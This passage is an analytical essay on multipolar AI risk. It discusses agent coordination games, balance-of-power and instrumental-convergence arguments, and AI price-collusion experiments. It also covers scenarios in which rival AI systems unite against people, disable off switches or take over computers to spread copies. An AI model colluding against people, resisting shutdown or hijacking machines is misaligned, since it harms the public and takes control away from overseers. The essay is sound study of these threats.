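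Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents turned inward because their training didn't reward them for contacting outsiders, but they didn't test this explanation. They also didn't train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, and they cite research in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when tasks were more complex. The decline may therefore have little to do with working in a team.

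Avalon's agents also became worse at reaching some outcomes that would have benefited them all. In one game, each of eight agents chose between hunting a stag, which succeeded only if at least six took part, and catching a hare, which brought a smaller but certain reward. The share who chose the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. Their reasoning included more doubts about whether the others would join in, but it didn't become more selfish.

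In another game, agents contributed much more to a shared fund when they could punish each other. With punishment, they gave 94% to 97% of what they had throughout training. Without it, their contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31%, and ended at about half.

In a third game, a crew of eight had enough air for only six, so two had to leave and die to save the rest. Until the last stage of training, enough agents always left in time. In that stage, two of the 30 crews drew lots, but most of the agents they picked stayed, including one that had written, "Happy to go if the group thinks I should." Everyone still aboard in those two crews ran out of air.

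## Would rival AI systems cancel each other out?

Copies of one model can fail to cooperate, as Avalon's crews did. AI systems with different goals and competing owners might seem even less likely to unite against anyone. Some people therefore expect a multipolar scenario to be fairly safe, because every system would have rivals of similar ability that could restrain it.

### Safety in numbers

Hanson, who argued in 2008 that one AI was unlikely to overtake the whole world, defends a version of this view in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He considers "lawful capitalism" the most likely future. In that future, many organizations supply AI systems, the best system in each area has competitors that are nearly as good, and law and competition push suppliers to give customers what they want. An organization whose AI misbehaves usually suffers most of the resulting harm, so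 it has reason to test for problems. Hanson points out that teams of advertisers already outmatch any individual customer. People cope by listening to competing persuaders and trusting other teams to advise them, and he thinks they can do the same with persuasive AI.

This argument doesn't require AI systems to be kind. Hanson accepts that a coalition of them might seize other people's property, and that most humans might then die. But any coalition that briefly has a majority of force could try this today, as working adults could by robbing the retired. He thinks what stops them is mainly fear, rather than affection. They fear being punished, and they fear that one successful seizure would make it easier for others to rob them later.

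Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes a more specific claim: designers can prevent AI systems from colluding even if the systems are far more capable than people and none of them is trustworthy. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument, which depends on conditions like these:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
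| Effect of one defector | Small | Ruins the plan |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Limited |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe |

Suppose 20 AI critics check a plan that contains a deception, and each has a one in five chance of exposing it. The deception survives about 1% of the time if the critics decide independently, but 80% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

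Drexler writes about systems that answer questions for designers who control what each system learns and which others it can contact. Agents that trade for different companies would often not fit this description, since they meet repeatedly and can see each other's prices.

### Different goals, same means

The usual reply to the balance-of-power argument starts from instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to want the same means. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. An AI can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. Most goals also give it reasons to acquire resources and information, and to stop anyone from changing its goals. Rival systems with nothing else in common might then share an interest in taking resources from people and disabling the off switch.

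*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. The four endings have different rewards, and the robot maximizes its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards to the endings. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to avoid shutdown.

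Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the same reasoning applies whenever the long-run options behind one door include a copy of those behind the other. They define power as the best result an agent could achieve, averaged over possible goals. If each reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it has shut down and 3/4 if it can still choose among the three rooms.

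Turner and colleagues' proof covers agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. "Most goals" means most ways of reassigning the rewards, but designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power disempowers other agents, and an argument about rivals requires that understanding.

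Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the claim with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and environment. If one option keeps open everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the first option. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict which one these agents will probably make.

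A version of the proof with ten possible outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the chance of an outcome the agent likes:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

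The first agent should rule out the outcome it dislikes, and the second should favor the one it likes. We can't tell which option an unknown agent will prefer without knowing how easy it is to please.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. It is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. In a multipolar world, even the strongest agents may have no such chance, and seeking power may be risky. This partly supports the balance-of-power argument, since capable rivals can make a grab for power less attractive. But although power-seeking is harder to predict in such a world, it may not be rare.

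### Does one agent's power reduce another's?

Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each friend has absolute power over the pizza. With four friends, adding up their powers counts control of one pizza four times. Power becomes scarce only when people want different things and won't give way.

Turner and colleagues' definition covers a single agent. One simple extension defines a player's power as the best result they could get, given what the others are doing. In a zero-sum game, the players' actual results sum to zero. Each player's best possible result is at least as good as their actual one, so their powers sum to zero or more.

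In matching pennies, the players' powers sum to zero if both choose at random, because neither can do better than break even. But if both always show heads, the player who wants the coins to match already wins a point per round, and the other could win a point per round by switching to tails. Their powers then sum to 2, although they can't both win. So even between complete opponents, one player's gain in power equals the other's loss only while neither plays in a way the other could exploit.

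### A hundred agents pushing

The argument from instrumental convergence looks very strong in an example with invented numbers. Imagine 100 agents that each push on the world with a strength of 1. Each push has a component of 0.3 in a direction that all the agents share, and a component of about 0.95 in a random direction at right angles to it. The shared components sum to 30, while the random ones mostly cancel and sum to only about 10. Together, the agents therefore push mainly in the shared direction, even though they agree on little.

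More rivals would make this worse. The shared part grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the random part grows only with the square root of that number. With ten agents the two are about equal, and with 10,000 the shared part is about 30 times as large.

Agents that all want more resources push toward different outcomes, because each wants the resources for itself. Two children who both want the last slice of cake are in conflict for the same reason. The agents' efforts add up only if some outcome would satisfy all of them.

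Suppose instead that the 100 agents and a human population own everything between them, and the total is fixed. Each agent takes one unit in total, in equal amounts from the other 99 agents and the human population, which counts as one owner. Each agent gains 1 unit and loses 0.99, while the people lose 1 unit and gain nothing. Nearly all the taking cancels out among the agents, and their combined net gain of 1 unit comes from the people.

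If the people could take back one unit in the same way, everyone would gain one unit and lose one, so nothing would change. The agents' efforts combine only against a third party that has something they want and can't defend it as well as they can. How much that party loses depends on whom the agents target. If they all target the people because they are easiest to take from, the people lose 100 units. If the agents spend all their effort on each other, the people lose nothing directly, though the fighting may still harm them.

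### Two AIs and the people between them

With only two AI systems, it's easier to see when rivalry protects people. Suppose strength comes from resources, and the stronger side always wins. System A has a strength of 6, system B has 5, and the people have 2.

Suppose AI system A is stronger than its rival B, but B and the people together are stronger than A, by 7 to 6. If B helps A rob the people, B will have no ally when A turns on it. B therefore has a good reason to defend the people, even if it doesn't care about them.

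This protection disappears if the people are too weak to affect the result. If B has a strength of only 3, B and the people have 5 between them, and A still beats them. The protection can also disappear if A and B can make a deal that both will keep. In the original example, A could take 0.5 of the people's 2 units and let B have the other 1.5. Both systems would then have a strength of 6.5, and B would no longer need an ally.

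Rival powers in human history have sometimes left a weaker party independent and sometimes agreed to divide what they wanted. In the nineteenth century, Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because it lay between British and French colonies and both empires found a buffer useful, although it lost territory to both. In 1494, Spain and Portugal agreed to divide newly discovered lands along a line through the Atlantic, without consulting the people who lived there.

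Two systems may have a reason to make a deal even if each wants the whole world for itself. Suppose control of the world is worth 1 to whichever system gets it, and anything else is worth 0. If people would switch both systems off without a deal, each can expect 0. If the systems together get rid of the people and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. Their goals conflict, but the game isn't zero-sum, because both lose if they are switched off.

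People could make a competing offer by letting a system that exposed the other's plan keep running and own something. A system with more modest goals might prefer that to a coin toss, but it would have to believe that people would keep their promise. Some legal scholars therefore propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make enforceable contracts, so that they gain more from peaceful trade with people than from conflict.

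Those who expect AI systems to unite often argue that the systems would find it easier to trust each other than to trust people. Two systems might inspect each other's code, or build a successor that served both their goals and hand their resources to it. This would require a major advance, because nobody can reliably read a goal from the huge collections of numbers that make up today's models. If people had access to the same advance, they could use it to check AI systems too.

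Instrumental convergence may also favor peace. Theft and war hinder agents with almost any goal, so rival systems might all want property rights and courts. People would benefit if the same rules protected everyone. But the systems could keep the peace among themselves with rules that didn't protect people, much as Spain and Portugal agreed to divide lands outside Europe without regard for the people living there.

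### Competing sellers that stopped competing

Markets offer a more immediate test, because customers rely on rivalry between sellers to keep prices down. In one of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic put three to eight AI agents in a pricing game where they all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from whoever is cheapest, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

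Given a private channel, the agents began to collude in the first round, when one warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin." By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

Completely selfish sellers can have good reasons to keep prices high together. Suppose four sellers pay $10 for each item, 100 customers buy one item each per round, and all four sellers charge $15. Each sells 25 items and earns $125 per round. A seller that drops its price to $14.99 gets every customer and earns $499 that round, but the others may then cut their prices to $10 and leave no profit for anyone. If all four keep charging $15, each earns $500 over four rounds, slightly more than the seller that undercut the others. With eight sellers, earning $500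 each would take eight rounds, so undercutting becomes more tempting as the number of sellers grows, as Drexler's conditions suggest. In both cases, customers together pay $500 more per round at the high price than they would at cost.

Sellers in fierce competition may also charge the same price, so identical prices don't prove collusion. Collusion and competition differ in how far the price is above cost, but Anthropic doesn't report that, or how many times it ran the game. The explicit agreements are therefore better evidence of collusion than the matching prices.

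The agents were also all Claude models. Copies of a model tend to behave alike, but this doesn't always help them cooperate. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Agents from different developers might find it harder to settle on a high price, but a public price list would still let them watch and punish each other.

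### Harm without an agreement

Rivals can also harm a third party without any agreement. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) imagines software that can manage a company. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through every industry, and the automated firms increasingly trade with each other. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they have harmed consumers. By the time people realize that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Eventually the firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

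In another version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers, and the outcome is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues whichever agents perform each step. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, if one firm slows down, its competitors can take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safe.

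In the fastest version, three networks of self-building factories spread across the Earth. To avoid a war, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each expands as fast as it can in case the others attack later. The networks hold each other in check, but their rivalry gives each a reason to use up its sector faster.

Critch also describes two countries that deter each other with systems that retaliate automatically and with overwhelming force. One of the systems malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Until then, an observer might have cited the two countries as proof that a balance of power works.

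These are stories, so they show at most that such failures are possible. One objection is that a fully automated firm could serve its shareholders faithfully and still be as efficient as any other. Shareholders need drinking water too, so it isn't obvious why competition would favor firms that destroy it. A partial answer is that firms may be in the same position as the households in the smoky valley. Governments can prevent this with taxes or rules, as they have for many kinds of pollution. In one of Critch's versions, governments try this, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and the stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose influence.

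*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument from firms to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems fill these roles instead, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content, even if every AI system follows orders. One reply is that people would have their own AI systems, which could warn them of the danger and help them act together. That would help most while governments still depended on their citizens.

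Hanson expects some of the same changes but finds them less alarming. He thinks AI systems may gradually become richer than people, who might no longer be at the center of civilization but could still live comfortably. AI systems would be easy to copy, so competition would keep their wages low, and people could do well by owning other things, such as land, energy, patents and computer hardware. But most people own little of this. Hanson thinks AI could take most jobs quite suddenly, in which case many people might starve without enough charity. He suggests that people buy insurance against this, backed by a worldwide portfolio of such assets. The insurance would work only if the courts, or whatever had replaced them, still enforced the claims of people who no longer had much economic or military power.

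## Is a large enough collective a superintelligence?

Some writers conclude that superintelligence arrived long ago, in the form of human collectives. The economist Glen Weyl, in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples because they can do things that people can't do alone. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis describes corporations and nation states as intelligences with their own goals, which don't match human goals very well.

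People who accept the comparison draw opposite lessons from it. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) reports that the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, in his 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, described corporations as "slow AIs" that show what happens when people build something to pursue growth above every moral concern. On this view, technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are really describing their own companies. The physicist Garrett Lisi, in Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, calls corporations sociopaths but adds that they have done a lot of good and mostly obey the law. He expects companies run by superintelligent machines to follow the same rules and give people better and cheaper goods. He worries more about governments, which write their own laws.

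### Faster, larger or better

Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing mind or organization across many general fields. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better.

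AISafety.info places corporations closest to the collective form of superintelligence. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity in Einstein's place. Bostrom's definition also excludes today's corporations, since an existing organization can't far outperform itself. It is more useful to ask which tasks a larger group does better.

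The example of the physicists is a guess, but a simple calculation makes it plausible. Suppose the scores of average physicists' ideas follow a bell curve with a mean of 100, and about two-thirds of them fall between 90 and 110. If each physicist has one idea, the best of a hundred ideas will score about 125 on average, the best of ten thousand about 139, and the best of a million about 149. A single physicist whose ideas averaged 140 would match the best of the ten thousand about half the time.

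Real physicists can gain more than this by building on each other's work. Einstein relied on his friend Marcel Grossmann to find the right mathematics. But a group also has to recognize its best idea. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator at first took for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, but a committee of strong players would probably have voted against it.

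### Aircraft and Go

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky also argues that the comparison depends on the type of task. Boeing can design a much better passenger aircraft than any of its engineers could alone, because they can divide up the work. A company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 would have done little better than its best player, and would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. He notes that people can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, and that many companies seem worse at strategy than their chief executives.

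Companies also have no advantage in speed when each step of a task depends on the last. A large company can do a great deal of work in a year and still take weeks to answer a letter. This slowness makes companies easier to regulate, because a government may be able to respond before they do.

A company's employees do not all pursue its interests. An executive may give up a profitable plan for fear of prosecution. Employees who arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to other people. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object if it pursued a goal that left no room for humans, such as turning them into paperclips, Yudkowsky's usual example.

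These restraints depend on having human employees. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* imagines a battery company whose inventor wants to improve the world, whose workers want to support their families and whose chief executive wants a yacht. The company then replaces them all with machines because doing so is more profitable. Its official goal stays the same, but it loses most of the people who might have wanted something else or refused an order. It would still have human shareholders and customers, so it might still serve people.

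Yudkowsky argues that although humanity has survived corporations, this is poor evidence that it would survive a superintelligent machine, if that machine could think much faster than people, improve its own design and act with a single purpose. He also argues that superintelligence is no less dangerous just because corporations can be dangerous too.

His Go example has a weakness, because a company did beat a world champion at Go by building AlphaGo. Anyone who compares companies with superintelligence therefore has to decide whether a company's inventions count as part of its ability.

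### One champion against the world

Chess can test whether a crowd is better at strategy than its members. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played an online game against the World Team, which was open to anyone who wanted to vote. The team had a day for each move and played the one with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves, and Yudkowsky cites the result as evidence that adding people doesn't help much with such tasks.

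The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. About 50,000 people, most of them far weaker than Kasparov, voted on the team's moves. Yet Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and said he had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old and one of the team's four official advisers. She gathered the best analysis from the team's forum and from stronger players, and organized it into a public tree of possible moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move she recommended. Nielsen thinks this made the team stronger than any of its members.

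Nielsen and Yudkowsky can both be right, because a group can outperform its best member and still lose to someone better. The game is also weaker evidence for the power of large numbers than it seems. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the advisers' suggestions, and that 10 to 20 people became regular analysts on the forum. One of Nielsen's readers argued that the slow pace removed many of Kasparov's usual advantages, since everyone could consult books and try moves on a board. The reader would have bet on three lesser grandmasters against Kasparov if they could analyze together. But Kasparov had advisers and computers too, and could read most of the team's plans.

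Voting also caused problems. An inferior move narrowly won the vote on move 51, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Later analysis suggests that the team could still have drawn on move 54 but chose a losing move. On move 58, a late email kept Krush's recommendation off the voting page.

A larger crowd did better in 2025. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew with a crowd on the website Chess.com after 32 moves. The crowd had five coaches, and the game used a random arrangement of the back-row pieces, which made memorized openings less useful. The crowd cast about 508,000 votes, or roughly 16,000 per move, so only about one in nine of the 143,000 registered players voted on a typical move. On move five, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and the crowd avoided it by only 700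 votes.

Free chess programs now play much better than Carlsen, so the draw would mean less if many voters had used one. The popularity of such a bad move suggests that most hadn't, at least at that stage. Crowds also don't reliably hold champions to a draw. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. A crowd that can sometimes draw with the best human is very strong, but a superintelligence should win easily.

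### Do groups have a general ability?

A superintelligence would have to be good at many things besides chess. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that groups, like individuals, have a general ability. Groups of two to five people that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. This ability depended less on the members' own intelligence than on how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they took turns speaking.

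Other psychologists disputed both findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reexamined the published data in 2017 and argued that it did not support a single general factor. That year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported experiments with 312 people in which the members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Woolley, Christoph Riedl and others replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies. They found support for a general factor, and also found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill.

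Even if Woolley's side is right, a general factor only shows that some groups are better than others across many tasks. It doesn't show that any group is far better than its best member, or that a group of five thousand would be better than a group of five.

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a group ability in a much larger population, the more than two million AI agents on the social network Moltbook. They posted 2,158 very difficult exam questions from accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents, and checked whether any reply contained the right answer. Only 0.19% of the questions got a correct reply, while GPT-5.2 by itself answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

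The main reason is that 98.4% of the questions received no replies. Of the 35 that did, four received at least one correct reply, while the two models working alone got five and seven of the 35 right. These differences are too small to mean much. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the same 35 questions for another part of the study, it got three right.

Easier tasks had the same problem. In one test, Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level math problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three got no replies from other agents. Of the 12 replies that attempted a solution, 11 were correct. In another test, agents only had to continue a sequence of numbers. Thirty-five of the 50 posts got no replies, and only six of the 17 replies to the others continued the sequence correctly.

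The study shows that a large population doesn't automatically solve problems as a group. Its agents had no shared task and no reason to answer, so it doesn't show what two million agents could do if someone organized them. Exam questions posted on a human social network might not get many useful replies either.

### When the members are copies

A population of AI copies could avoid several of the limits that Yudkowsky identified in corporations. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) examine how AI might progress from roughly the level of an average person to superintelligence. They describe groups of AI agents as one possible route, alongside larger models, new methods and AI that improves itself.

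One demanding definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must do this on virtually every kind of task, in a tenth of the time or less. The limits on time and technology prevent the imaginary experts from building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer, but they don't rule out every invention. A group with these resources might well have built something like AlphaGo, in which case the human standard for Go would itself be superhuman.

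No existing corporation meets this standard. OpenAI's team of about 10,000 agents may have met it on one problem, the Navier–Stokes question, but that proof doesn't show that the team could outperform every large organization at medicine, diplomacy and running an airline.

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that copies of an AI agent have over human employees. An organization can copy an agent along with everything it has learned, so a new member doesn't need years of training. Identical agents can also pool what they learn by combining the changes to their weights, without explaining it in words. An AI chief executive that could talk to every employee would need fewer layers of management. Faster computers can also speed up each agent, which no company can do for its human staff.

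The last advantage means that a group of copies could be both a speed superintelligence and a collective one. Genewein and colleagues argue that if millions of human-level systems each ran orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, it would be hard to deny that together they were superintelligent. But they leave open how much copies of one model can gain from working together, since human groups benefit from members with different skills. The experiments with conflicting tasks and group conformity also showed that copies don't necessarily act with one purpose.

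### A hundred times as many researchers

The gains from adding copies matter most in research, where new discoveries could lead to better AI and so to more copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective supply of computing, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. That would be enough, in principle, to replace each AI agent running today with more agents than there are people on Earth.

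Models of economic growth usually discount increases in the number of researchers, because researchers who work at the same time may duplicate each other's work. The models relate the speed of progress to the number of researchers by an exponent, λ, like the one for cities and companies. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would speed up progress only tenfold, and a hundredfold speedup would require ten thousand times as many.

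*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why λ is hard to estimate. Progress also slows because ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and historical data mix the two effects. Over the long run, the model predicts:

growth of technology = λ × growth in researchers / β

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%, λ could be 1 and β 3.2, or λ could be 0.5 and β 1.6. Both pairs fit the past equally well. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would at once become a hundred times faster under the first pair and ten times faster under the second. We therefore can't use centuries of slow growth to predict the effect of suddenly adding many AI researchers.

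A fixed λ may also be too optimistic for very large groups. With λ at 0.5, ten billion times as many researchers would still speed up progress 100,000 times. Philip Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026) that there must be a limit to this speedup at any given time. In one example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

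Trammell therefore adds a second ingredient, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as a simulator that can test many factory designs at once, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to use them all. In a field where AI researchers make AI better, this leads to three possible outcomes:

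- If parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers, progress can accelerate as the usual models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Trammell thinks automated research will still probably cause an explosion in technology, and that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. But he expects replacing people with AI to raise the limit, not remove it. Training a model takes many steps in sequence, and a million researchers still need a million useful things to do. Copies of a current model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one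 Einstein and one Bohr. Later systems could be more varied than any human team, because developers can retrain a model much more freely than anyone can retrain a person.

Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools change that point. Holding the time and the problem fixed would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

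### A threshold in numbers

Adding members can also make a sudden difference, even if each one contributes very little. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of AI agents that try to take over computers without permission and use them to run more agents. In every round, some agents disappear, for example because someone detects them and shuts them down. The population grows if it gains more agents than it loses.

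If the agents work independently, doubling their number doubles both the gains and the losses, so whether the population grows or shrinks depends only on how capable each agent is, not on the population's size. If they work together and larger groups succeed more often, there may be a critical size below which a population shrinks and above which it grows, even though the individual agents are equally capable. Ecologists see this pattern in animals that survive better in groups.

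In one example with invented numbers, a population of agents grows if its joint attempts succeed more than 20% of the time and shrinks if they succeed less often. Sixteen agents succeed only 10% of the time, so their population shrinks. Each doubling of the population lowers the chance of failure by only about 2.4% of its previous value, from 90% to just under 88% for the first doubling. Even so, a population of more than about 463 agents would grow, so a laboratory that tested only sixteen would miss the danger.

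The threshold depends heavily on how much collaboration helps. Crawley and Tanaka estimated this from published results for one, four and sixteen agents on a computer-security test. Their estimates varied with how much reasoning the agents did. The lowest would move the threshold in the example to about 1,800 agents, and the highest to about 90. Three group sizes can't show whether the trend continues to hundreds of agents, and the test didn't involve acquiring computers to run more agents. Crawley and Tanaka say their fits should not be extrapolated and the model doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

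The basic model also assumes that there are always more computers to take over and that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones. If either assumption fails, growth could slow or stop. In another version of the model, coordination becomes so difficult in large groups that populations above a second threshold shrink again. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how the group's abilities change, and repeat the tests for each new AI model.
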